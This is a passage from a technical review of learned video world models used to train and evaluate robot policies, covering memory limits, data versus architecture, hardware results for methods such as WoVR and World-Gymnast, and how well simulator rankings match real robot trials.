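Acting at random, without a model, scored 0.118. Curiosity therefore provided most of the benefit of expert data without an expert. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences are unreliable. On 10 familiar tasks, for example, the combined data scored lower than human play alone (0.308 against 0.384).

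The results also show that video accuracy can be misleading. Adding trajectories without any action improved the video by 13 decibels but lowered the task score from 0.276 to 0.163, because the model learned what the new scenes looked like without learning what an agent could do in them.

Most of the visual failure occurred because the tokenizer encoded the scene poorly. When Hansen and Wang kept the tokenizer fixed and trained only the dynamics model on the random trajectories, the predicted video remained 11 decibels worse than a still picture. An existing tokenizer trained on much broader video reconstructed the new scenes well without adaptation. This is good evidence that wider data can prevent some hallucinations, but the study covers only simulated tasks and a fairly small model. Hansen and Wang acknowledge that the findings may not carry over to real robots, which have noisy sensors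 and can observe only part of their surroundings.

### What a model remembers

These tests cover memory less well than physics. Physics-IQ includes experiments on occlusion and object permanence, but it tests only five seconds of video from a fixed camera. If a robot turns away from a table for a minute, a bowl on the table should still be there when the robot turns back. A direct test would turn the camera away from a scene for increasingly long periods and find when the returning view no longer matches the original.

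Many models have a fixed memory limit. If a model uses only the last W frames and actions, then

p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) = p(o_{t+1} | last W frames and actions, a_t).

Suppose the arm puts the lemon in one of two identical boxes, closes them, and the camera turns away. Once the frames from before the boxes closed have left the model's context window, the model cannot determine which box holds the lemon unless something still in the window shows which one. No amount of training data can recover the lost information. Dreamer 4's window is 9.6 seconds long, and that of Hansen and Wang's model is only 1.6 seconds (24 frames at 15 frames a second).

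A longer window may not be enough, because the model also has to keep track of what it contains. Vafa and colleagues tested this with a marker that moves left, right or stays still on a line of five positions. The models received only the moves, so they had to work out the position. All of them learned to predict legal moves perfectly. The team then trained them on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the marker's position, and checked whether they gave the same answer for two sequences of moves that ended in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48, while an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a compressed memory forward, scored 0.78.

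Experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. A model trained to reconstruct the board from the moves often got the board wrong, but the legal next moves on its board were still correct. Training a model to predict the next step encourages it to remember mainly what affects that step. In a video, an object behind the robot may not affect the next few hundred frames, so a video model probably gets little practice at remembering it.

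Even a scene that stays in view can change for no reason. When O'Mahony and colleagues gave Wan2.2 the same image for the beginning and end of a five-second clip, it often generated movement in between. They had to repeat the image every second to keep the scene still.

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) contrasts video generators with traditional world models that maintain an explicit state. A model with an explicit state can store the bowl's position for as long as necessary, but it still has to learn what to store, and mistakes in the stored state can persist too.

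### More data or a different structure?

Some researchers attribute a model's failures outside its training range to the data, and others to the model's structure. Larger datasets and models should eventually fix the problem if the data are the cause, but if the structure is at fault, a model could train on far more video and still not learn to generalize beyond it.

The best evidence for the data explanation is that the share of implausible videos fell from 67% to 10% when Kang and colleagues trained on more combinations of objects. Hansen and Wang's results also support it, since a small amount of well-chosen data made a large difference in new environments. Model size also helps on real experiments. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 scores 32.2 on Physics-IQ Verified, compared with 27.7 for the 5-billion-parameter version.

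Kang and colleagues' models did not reliably improve outside the training range, even with 100 times as much data. A network's structure can make a large difference even when the data stay the same. In slides from a talk, Keivan (2026) compared five small networks of similar size on the motion of three bodies that attract one another. A network designed to calculate the interaction between each pair of bodies performed more than ten times better than the others, including a transformer. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network of this type that recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, though its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

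K2V is also evidence that structure matters, since the smaller version of Wan2.2 scores 50.0 with K2V's planning step, far above the larger version without it. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that a video model which generates a whole clip at once can't do enough calculation in sequence. Whether the ninth domino falls depends on whether the eighth does, and so on back down the line, but the network's number of layers limits how many steps it can calculate in sequence, and extra denoising passes don't remove that limit. If this is right, more data won't help with long chains of events. The argument is weaker for models like Dreamer 4, which generate one frame at a time and can base each calculation on the last.

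The two explanations apply to different kinds of novelty. More varied data can teach a model to recombine familiar parts, which may cover much of what a household robot needs. But recordings can't be used to choose between two rules that agree on every recorded case. If all the balls in the data move at between 1 and 4 metres a second, "balls keep their speed" and "balls keep their speed if it is between 1 and 4" fit equally well. More clips from the same range won't rule out the second rule. The model needs either data on slower and faster balls or a structure that favours the simpler rule.

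A model's structure also has to suit the environment. Limiting a model to two past positions helped it find the force on a planet, but a robot simulator with the same limit would lose track of a bowl as soon as the gripper hid it. The survey *World Models* leaves open whether passive video can be enough, or whether a model must also learn from interaction or have physical knowledge built in.

Hansen and Wang's curiosity method is a practical way to choose new recordings as an agent's policy changes during training, as long as the warning signals detect the new situations in which the model is wrong.

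## Robots trained in learned simulators and tested on hardware

The most direct test of a learned simulator is to train a policy in it, run the policy on a real robot and count the successes. Several teams did this in 2026. Most of the policies improved, some greatly, but the gains varied widely between tasks. Few studies show how much the policies would have improved if they had been trained on the same robot data without a simulator.

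### World-Gymnast on a real arm

Sharma and colleagues tested World-Gymnast, whose training method the third section describes, on WidowX robot arms. They used AutoEval, a public platform where a separate policy resets the scene after each attempt. Each trained policy attempted each of four tasks 50 times, in five batches of ten.

World-Gymnast compares its trained policy with the starting policy, which had only copied demonstrations (SFT), and with two other policies trained from the same starting point. One made attempts in the video model and then learned to copy the successful ones. The other trained by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of the same robot setup.

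| Task | SFT | SFT plus imagined successes | Trained in SIMPLER | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 29.3% | 45.0% | 67.5% |

Chance can't explain the eggplant results, where successes at the sink task rose from 2 in 50 to 36 in 50. But the paper's headline figure, an 18-fold improvement, is 72% divided by 4%, so the starting policy's low success rate contributes a lot to it. World-Gymnast improved much less at opening the drawer and not at all at closing it. None of the four test tasks was in its training set, but 5 of its 17 training tasks involved an eggplant and none involved a drawer, which probably explains much of the difference.

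Copying imagined successes barely helped, even though it used as many imagined steps as World-Gymnast. World-Gymnast uses reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that copying is more vulnerable to false successes.

The comparison with SIMPLER is harder to interpret. SIMPLER had an advantage because the policy could practise on digital copies of the four test tasks. But the starting policy rarely completed any task in SIMPLER except closing the drawer, so it would have learned very little from a reward given only for success. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit as well. At every step, the policy earned 0.1 for each of five conditions it met, such as grasping or lifting the object, and 1 for success. A policy can collect many of these points without finishing the task, for example by holding an eggplant in the air.

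SIMPLER beat World-Gymnast only at closing the drawer, the one task that the starting policy could already complete in SIMPLER. Some of World-Gymnast's lead on the other tasks may therefore come from the difference in rewards rather than from more realistic physics. Still, a team choosing between the two methods would care about the combined result, and the starting policy could already succeed in the learned simulator, which was a practical advantage.

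Training the policy further in the video model, starting from the first camera image of a test scene, raised its success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100% without new robot data, but generally made it worse at other tasks. This could suit a robot that does one job for a long time, but a household robot would need to adapt without losing its other skills.

### Seven learned simulators compared

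*WorldArena 2.0* makes a cleaner comparison, using the hand-built simulator RoboTwin 2.0 in place of the real world. The team fitted each of seven learned simulators to the same 3,000 recordings from RoboTwin, trained a policy in each, and tested the policies in RoboTwin. The table shows the results obtained with a reward model that scores individual images.

| Where the policy trained | Press a bell | Adjust a bottle |
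|---|---|---|
| Copied demonstrations only | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Weakest learned simulator | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Best learned simulator | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| RoboTwin itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

Training in the best learned simulators improved policies about 70% as much as training in RoboTwin did. Training in the weakest improved them 20% as much on one task and 5% as much on the other. Errors in both the reward model and the predicted video contribute to the remaining gap, because only the policy trained in RoboTwin received RoboTwin's exact reward. WoVR led on one task and Ctrl-World on the other, whichever of the three kinds of reward model was used.

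All 42 combinations of simulator, task and reward beat copying alone, but each reported score is the best a policy achieved in repeated tests during a single training run. Random variation between tests would push the best score above the starting score even if training achieved nothing, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence of improvement. Reporting the best score also hides any later collapse, like the one Kieto saw in the battle game. The larger gains are probably real, but they show what training can achieve when engineers can use tests in the target environment to decide when to stop.

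The benefit was much smaller on hardware. A two-armed AgileX robot tried to lift a bottle ten times with each policy, and the team gave partial credit for reaching, grasping and lifting. Average progress was 10% after copying demonstrations, 25% after training in WoVR and 30% after training in Ctrl-World. Over ten attempts, gains of 15 and 20 percentage points are equivalent to 1.5 and 2 more complete lifts.

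### When imagined successes mislead training

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed *WoVR* around the problem of false success. In one of their examples, the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the real robot fails when it carries out the same plan. Such errors become more likely as a rollout gets longer.

The team's main practical remedy is to shorten the part the model has to predict. For each task, they estimate when the starting policy usually starts to fail, and begin some imagined rollouts from real frames recorded just before that moment. If a robot tends to drop the bread at step 120 of 160, the rollout can start at step 115, so the model doesn't have to predict the whole approach first. This applies the idea behind Janner and colleagues' short branches, but concentrates the rollouts where the policy most needs practice.

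The model also receives the episode's first frame at every step, along with the most recent frames, so that the background and objects don't drift. During training, the team adds a little noise to the recent frames, as in Dreamer 4.

On hardware, WoVR trained one policy for three tasks on a Franka arm and another for three tasks on an AgileX Piper arm. The team compared it with WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a video model but lacks these safeguards. Each policy made 30 attempts at each task.

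| Robot and task | Starting policy | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka: put a banana on a plate | 37% | 57% | 87% |
| Franka: put bread in a toaster | 70% | 77% | 90% |
| Franka: open a drawer | 47% | 60% | 63% |
| AgileX: fold a towel | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| AgileX: put a cube in a box | 23% | 27% | 33% |
| AgileX: put a tomato in a box and close the lid | 13% | 20% | 33% |

The Franka's average success rate rose from 51% to 80%, which is strong evidence that practice in the simulator helped. The starting policy often opened the gripper too early and dropped the bread, or reached the toaster and never let go. Both faults became much rarer after practice. The AgileX arm improved from 16% to 29%. Its sensors report the gripper's position less accurately, which practice in a video model can't fix. In repeat tests with a stronger starting policy, π0.5, the AgileX average rose from 34% to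 57%.

WoVR needed only 120 recorded attempts per task on the Franka and 180 to 210 on the AgileX. The Franka attempts ran at ten steps a second for at most 160 steps each, so they total no more than 32 minutes of movement per task, not counting resets. This little data was enough because the simulator started from Wan2.2, a video model already trained on general video, which supports the second section's reply to the circularity objection.

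The starting policy learned from only 25 demonstrations per Franka task, while the simulator used 120 further attempts. The hardware tests lack an important comparison with a policy trained to copy the successful attempts among those 120. If half succeeded, they would have provided about 60 extra examples, so some of the improvement might have been possible without a simulator.

Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison in LIBERO, a hand-built simulator that stood in for the real environment. Each method could use 2,500 attempts in each of four groups of tasks. Training directly on those attempts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%. WMPO and WoVR, which used the attempts to train a video model as a simulator, reached 50.9% and 69.5%. Learned simulators thus improved success much more with the same amount of experience. But GRPO uses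 each attempt only briefly before it needs new ones, so an algorithm that reuses old attempts would have been a stronger baseline.

### Giving doubtful successes less weight

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, took WoVR's simulator and added a network that estimates how far to trust each stretch of eight generated frames. To train this network, they generated video from recorded actions and measured how it differed from the real recording in appearance, depth, movement and image quality. The network learned to predict the combined difference as a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, it changes the reward R to

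R̂ = (1 − αH) · R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, a success with H = 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1, while a failure still earns 0. The method therefore acts on false successes, the type of error that the theory in the fourth section identifies as the most dangerous.

The penalty has no effect when a doubtful success is the only success in its group, which is also when a false success does the most harm. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of eight attempts, the only success has an advantage of +2.47 whether it earns 0.76 or 1. If the group also contains one fully trusted success, the advantages are +1.89 for the trusted success and +1.31 for the doubtful one that earns 0.76, compared with +1.62 each without the penalty, so the policy learns more from the trusted one.

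The network seems good at spotting errors. People judged 18 of 50 generated LIBERO clips to be hallucinated, and the network's scores separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality scored 0.31, worse than random guessing, so if anything the hallucinated clips looked slightly better than the others.

The penalty had mixed effects on policies. After 200 training steps in LIBERO, it raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on tasks that vary the layout of objects, and from 49.6% to 52.2% on tasks that vary the objects themselves. On tasks that vary the goal, success fell from 64.0% to 61.6%, though a stronger penalty (α = 1) raised it to 66.2%. Engineers can only find the right strength by testing in the target environment, and Ha and Schmidhuber had the same difficulty with temperature in Doom.

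On a G1 humanoid robot, each policy made 20 attempts to put a tissue in a box and 20 to hang headphones on a stand. The starting policy succeeded in 27 of the 40 attempts, WoVR, with no later retraining of its simulator, in 29, and HaWMPO in 32. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Training from scratch

Amigo and colleagues trained policies from scratch in a learned simulator, whereas the policies described so far all began by copying demonstrations. They used the pairing of a large and a small model described in the third section. Most of their data was "play", recordings of an operator moving the robot around and touching things without trying to complete a particular task. They tested each policy ten times on the real robot.

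| Robot and task | Robot data | Amigo and colleagues' method | PPO in the same simulator | Copying demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes a T-shaped block into position | 4 hours | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | not tested |
| Four-legged robot pushes a cube into a goal | 12 hours | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Humanoid lifts a box by its handle | 20.9 hours | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

These results show that a policy can learn a real skill without an expert to copy. On the humanoid, though, the results of this method and copying differed by a single attempt. The difference on the four-legged robot is probably larger than it looks, because the team counted copying as successful if the cube got close to the goal. The policy trained by copying tended to stop in front of the goal, and the cube never went fully in.

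PPO used the same simulator and reward model but did far worse, so an accurate simulator is not enough if the learning algorithm can't use it well. Accuracy also mattered, since the policies failed all ten attempts at every task when the team used the small model to generate the rollouts as well. On the humanoid recordings, the small model's predictions were less accurate than the large model's and were overconfident. The spread of its repeated predictions was only 28% of their error, compared with 67% for the large model.

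The four-legged robot took an average of 177 steps, or about 35 seconds, to score a goal, although its imagined episodes lasted only 64 steps. These episodes started from different recorded moments, like the branches used by Janner and colleagues.

Training in a simulator also reduced the need for real experience. The humanoid policy practiced for 111 hours in a simulator built from 20.9 hours of robot data, a ratio of about five to one. For the T-shaped block, the ratio was about 55 to one. But 20.9 hours is still a lot of data for lifting one box. Amigo and colleagues trained most parts of their simulators from scratch, and they expect starting from a large pretrained video model to reduce the need for data. WoVR used half an hour of data per task, which suggests they are right, although its policies also started from demonstrations.

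### Repairing the model with new real data

Amigo and colleagues found clear examples of model exploitation in their humanoid policies. In one rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the simulated box jumped into the hand. In another, the hand stayed at a distance while the box slid towards it. Both behaviours earned a high reward in the simulator but are impossible in reality.

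The team used this to find the simulator's mistakes. They ran each exploiting policy on the real robot, where the box stayed put, and added the recordings to the training data. Then they trained the simulator further and repeated the process. This took seven rounds and 4.4 hours of recordings, about a fifth of all the data for the task. Afterwards, the simulated box no longer jumped or slid when the robot made the same movements. Operators also explored the simulators by hand in virtual-reality headsets to find where the predictions failed.

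This works because running the policy on the robot exposes the model errors that affect training. Random recordings might never show a hand in a lifting pose with no box in it. The method needs a robot that can safely carry out a policy known to be bad, which is reasonable for a humanoid at a table but not for a car.

In WoVR's LIBERO experiments, new training data for the simulator helped more when it came from the improved policy than from the starting policy. A simulator trained on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy produced policies that averaged 75.8% on two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the starting policy raised the average to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%, a gain nearly four times as large. For comparison, starting rollouts near critical moments added 2.8 points.

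In the team's training curves, success in the simulator kept rising before the update while success in LIBERO lagged behind, and the two were closer afterward. Kieto found the same pattern in the battle game, so two very different environments now provide fairly good evidence that a simulator has to be updated as the policy changes. Jiang and colleagues skipped this update on the real robots to save effort. Instead, they recorded attempts by several versions of the starting policy to get more variety from the beginning.

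Retraining World-Gymnast's video model on real recordings of the test tasks raised the success rate for closing the drawer from 62% to 95%. This is limited evidence for retraining, because practice from a single image had already reached 100% on that task without new recordings. Results on the eggplant or drawer-opening tasks would have been more informative.

### Recording demonstrations inside a simulator

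A person can steer the simulated robot and record demonstrations for a policy to copy, instead of letting the policy learn by trial and error. This avoids most model exploitation, because the person isn't searching for simulator errors that raise a score.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built a video model that runs at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. An operator moves a control device over an empty table while the screen shows a simulated robot grasping a mug. For four real tasks (pushing a T-shaped block, sweeping a pile, placing a mug on a plate and threading a rope through clips), the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations in the simulator and 100 on the real two-armed robot. They then trained several kinds of policy on each set and tested each policy ten times per task on the real robot. Scores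 include partial credit, for example for grasping the mug without placing it.

| Policy | Score after simulated demonstrations | Score after real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Simulated demonstrations were about as good as real ones for the first two policies but clearly worse for π0.5, the most general of the three, so the team's conclusion that the two are comparable is too broad. Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* (2026), an account by the first author, adds that the policies kept working when people disturbed the objects. It also describes the simulated rope either entering a clip or swinging past it, depending on the operator's movements, a kind of response that many video models lack.

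The simulator did not save robot time in this experiment. Training it took about 600 recordings of play per task, which one person collected in six hours, or about 36 seconds each. The largest set of demonstrations in the tests was 100, which would take an hour to record on a real robot at that rate. The simulator is therefore worth that effort only if people record many more demonstrations in it, use it to test policies as well, or share it with people who have no robot. All of these are plausible, and the team has put a version online that anyone can try.

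*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), from a related group, extends the same approach to 3D. Its 3D World Simulator predicts a cloud of coloured points instead of a flat image, so it can show the same scene from any camera, including one on the robot's wrist. It can also predict what touch sensors on the fingers would register. It needed about two hours of data per task, a third as much as the earlier simulator. The team reports that policies trained only on generated data performed about as well as policies trained on real data, and shows them folding cloth, inserting a plug and pushing a T-shaped block on the real robot.

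Touch could supply the information about force that video lacks. In a separate experiment in *WorldArena 2.0*, adding touch sensors to a robot policy raised its successes at grasping a potato chip and wiping a table from 7 to 15 out of 40. Like RoboJEPA, the 3D simulator makes only one prediction for each action, so it is poorly suited to showing the operator a range of possible accidents. According to the project's online demo, the cloth will also look strange if a user moves the arms to positions not covered by the training data.

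Video models that generate demonstrations without a person at the controls have done much worse. *WorldArena 2.0* used six of them to produce training data from an image and a written instruction, then tested the resulting policies on a real robot. One policy poured water in 4 of 10 attempts, and none of the others managed more than 1. The best policy for wiping a table succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts. Software infers the movements in these demonstrations from the generated video, so errors in either the video or the inferred movements can spoil the data.

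### Short tasks, few trials and a good start

These experiments cover a narrow range of conditions, as the table shows for four of the projects.

| Project | Robot data for the simulator | Length of an imagined attempt | Real attempts per policy and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-Gymnast | Large public collections, none from the test scenes at first | Up to 40 steps | 50 |
| WoVR | 120 to 210 attempts per task | Up to 160 or 224 steps (16 or 22 seconds) | 30 |
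| Amigo and colleagues | 4 to 21 hours per task | 64 steps (6 to 13 seconds) | 10 |
| Interactive World Simulator | 6 hours per task | About 200 steps (20 seconds) | 10 |

Nearly all the tasks take place on a table or in a sink, in front of a camera that can see everything important. Apart from the four-legged robot, no robot has to move around a room and remember what it left behind. Jiang and colleagues expect errors to accumulate faster with longer tasks and moving robots, because the view changes and the robot touches more kinds of things. A 20-second attempt also fits within a fairly short memory, so these results are weak evidence of whether the same methods would work for clearing a kitchen.

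Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a policy succeeds 8 times out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%, and for 7 out of 10 the range is 40% to 89%. Even 50 attempts measure only one trained policy. Training again with a different random seed might produce a better or worse one, and most of these teams tested only one policy per method on the robot. The best evidence is therefore the large improvements, such as World-Gymnast's with the eggplant and WoVR's with the banana, and the gains that several teams found with different robots and simulators.

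Most of the reinforcement learning also depended on a policy that could already do the task some of the time. Jiang and colleagues collected more demonstrations for harder tasks, up to 75, so that the policy would be good enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. Amigo and colleagues trained without a starting policy, but for two of their three tasks people had to label which images deserved a reward, and the simulators needed many hours of data from the same robot in the same room.

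## Whether success in the simulator predicts success on a real robot

The robot teams in the previous section needed hundreds of real trials to compare a handful of policies. If a learned simulator ranked policies in the same order as real trials, engineers could make most of those comparisons without hardware. Researchers test this with paired evaluation, in which they run the same policies in the simulator and on the robot, with matching scenes and instructions, and compare the success rates. This measures decision accuracy directly. Agreement is often close, but it depends heavily on which policies and tasks the researchers choose, and even close agreement doesn't show that the simulator is safe to train in.

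### Two measures of agreement

Let R_i be the real success rate of policy i and S_i the rate in the simulator, with averages R̄ and S̄. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[Σ(R_i − R̄)² · Σ(S_i − S̄)²].

It is 1 if the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, and about 0 if there is no linear relationship. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates, |R_i − R_j|. Otherwise it is 0. MMRV takes the worst violation for each of the N policies and averages them:

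MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j violation(i, j).

A low value means that the simulator confuses only policies that perform about equally well in reality.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

Here r is about 0.86 and MMRV about 0.13. Both values look respectable, but an engineer who trusted this simulator would deploy B, which succeeds 20 percentage points less often than A on the real robot. Adding a fourth policy that always fails, both in the simulator and in reality, raises r to 0.95 and lowers MMRV to 0.10, even though the simulator still ranks B above A.

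The spread of the policies matters a great deal. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the real success rates,

r ≈ 1 / √(1 + σ_e² / σ_R²),

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the errors and σ_R that of the real rates. With errors of 4 points, r is 0.98 for policies whose real success varies by 20 points, but only 0.60 for policies that vary by 3.

Neither measure detects a consistent bias. A simulator that halved every success rate would get a perfect score on both, so it could help an engineer choose between policies but not decide whether the chosen policy is reliable enough to deploy.

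### SIMPLER, a hand-built comparison

SIMPLER, described in the previous section as a place to train policies, was first built to evaluate them. Li and colleagues reasoned that it needed only enough realism to rank policies in the same order as tests on the real robot. They adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded commands as the real one had, placed photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects, and matched the colours and textures. They only estimated friction and mass. Varying these within plausible limits changed success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well.

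For six policies on three groups of tasks, the average correlation was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056. A common shortcut, measuring how closely each policy reproduces recorded expert actions, did worse, with a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. Three of the six policies were the same network saved at the start of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end, which made the ranking easier.

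A prediction about new conditions is better evidence. In SIMPLER, Li and colleagues changed the colouring of the simulated arm, and the success rate of the policy Octo-Base went from 0% to 29%, while another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. They then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and again found that Octo-Base was more sensitive than RT-1-X.

SIMPLER has also badly underestimated a policy. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that Open-π0 did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink but had a high success rate on the real robot. The error depends on the policy, so a simulator that predicts real results well for six policies may not do so for a seventh. The simulated tasks also have to resemble the real ones. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between real results and results on a general collection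 of simulated tasks, but 0.895 when the simulations copied the real set-ups.

SIMPLER is mostly limited to rigid objects, needs fixed cameras, and requires people to prepare each scene. A learned simulator might avoid these limits.

### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the most thorough test of a learned simulator on hardware. The team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the views from a two-armed robot's four cameras, given the robot's planned poses. They checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a VLA policy.

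The test under familiar conditions used five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes in one compartment of a box. Some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately. Its success rates rose in line with the real ones but were consistently lower.

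The team then tested unfamiliar conditions. They used an image editor to change the first frame, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or a new object for the robot to handle. They also built matching scenes with real props and tested five of the policies. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect it least, the cloth more and the new objects most. Across the kinds of change, MMRV was 0.06 and r was 0.86. These figures are rough because there were only four kinds of change.

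The simulator also compared the five policies well when the scene had a new background or a distraction. New objects were the hardest case because all the policies did badly with them, which left little difference for the simulator to detect. The videos still showed how the policies failed. In one, the strongest policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but moved toward a more familiar banana.

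Mistakes like this may help explain why video models rank policies so well. To show a robot reaching for the wrong object, a model only has to predict where the arm goes, not how the object behaves once the gripper touches it. The Gemini Robotics Team acknowledges that the Veo simulator struggles with contact, especially with small objects, and shows an example in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. As policies stop making crude mistakes, more of the remaining failures will probably involve contact, and the policies will get harder to rank. The team also lists consistent video of a minute or more, automatic scoring and faster generation as unsolved problems.

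### Searching for unsafe behaviour

A simulator can also run tests that would be dangerous on a real robot. The Gemini Robotics Team generated scenes that contained a hazard and paired each with an ambiguous request. They used a language model to discard any case where the picture or the request alone showed what was safe. They then ran their strongest policy in the simulator and looked for harmful behaviour.

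The simulated robot touched a person's hand when asked to grab a red block quickly. When asked to close a laptop, it closed it with a pair of scissors still inside, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

This use is valuable because even one confirmed case gives engineers something to fix. But the team presents only examples, so it is unclear how many predicted hazards were false alarms or how many real hazards the simulator missed. A search that finds nothing would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

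### WorldGym and newer evaluators

WorldGym, by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGym*, needs only one real image to start a rollout, and a vision-language model scores the result. The test used three policies and 17 tasks. As *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) explains, the real success rates on these tasks come from an earlier published study. PaperNotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the paper, gives the results:

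| Policy | Real robot | WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

WorldGym's average success rates differ from the real ones by only 3 to 4 points, and it ranks the three policies correctly. The ranking is an easy test, however, because OpenVLA is far ahead and the other two are almost tied in reality. The correlation for individual tasks, 0.78, is a better guide. Errors on different tasks partly cancel out in the averages, so WorldGym is better at finding the best policy overall than the best one for a particular task.

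Some newer papers report almost perfect agreement between simulated and real results. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' simulated results and their results on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each tested in 90 matched sessions. Results in the Interactive World Simulator from the previous section also tracked real performance closely.

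The 0.983 is less impressive than it sounds because the world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of commands for each session. The policy never reacted to a generated frame, so its responses could not amplify the model's mistakes. If the commands come from a real run, they may even contain clues to the outcome, for example when the arm goes back for a second grasp. Replaying commands is a good test of a model's predictions, but it can't replace real trials of a new policy or show how well the model would work for training.

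The direction of the bias also varies. The Veo simulator underestimated how often policies succeed, while *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the models it tested made tasks easier than they were on the robot, though it used only three policies and gave each five real attempts per task. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early version of the WorldGym paper, found both biases in one model. Compared with a hand-built simulator, the model underestimated policies whose actions resembled its training data and overestimated the others.

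In *DreamTrue* (2026), which replayed commands from four policies, the bias was worst for weak policies. The baseline world models turned failed grasps into successes, and the line that best fitted their predictions was

S = 0.919R + 0.087.

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. Better training on the effects of actions nearly removed this bias. The comparison was again with a hand-built simulator.

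### Where the correlation broke down

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested seven world models under harder conditions, using the hand-built simulator RoboTwin as the reference. Five policies each attempted 20 two-armed tasks, 50 times per task, and had to react to the generated video. The researchers calculated the correlation across policies for each task, then averaged over tasks. They also checked whether policies failed at the same stage of the task, such as grasping or placing.

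| Compared with the original RoboTwin runs | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failures at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, run again | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 |

Four of the seven models were useless or worse for choosing a policy for a given task. Chance variation between attempts can't be the main reason, because running RoboTwin again gave 0.94. The task-by-task calculation doesn't fully explain it either, since SIMPLER reached 0.92 that way, though its spread of policies helped. The need to react to generated video probably explains some of the difference from the near-perfect results, and the way the team adapted each model to RoboTwin may also contribute.

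Even DW05, the best at predicting success, was poor at predicting where policies fail. When a policy called FastWAM had to arrange blocks by size, it failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of attempts and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, those figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would have worked on placing instead of grasping.

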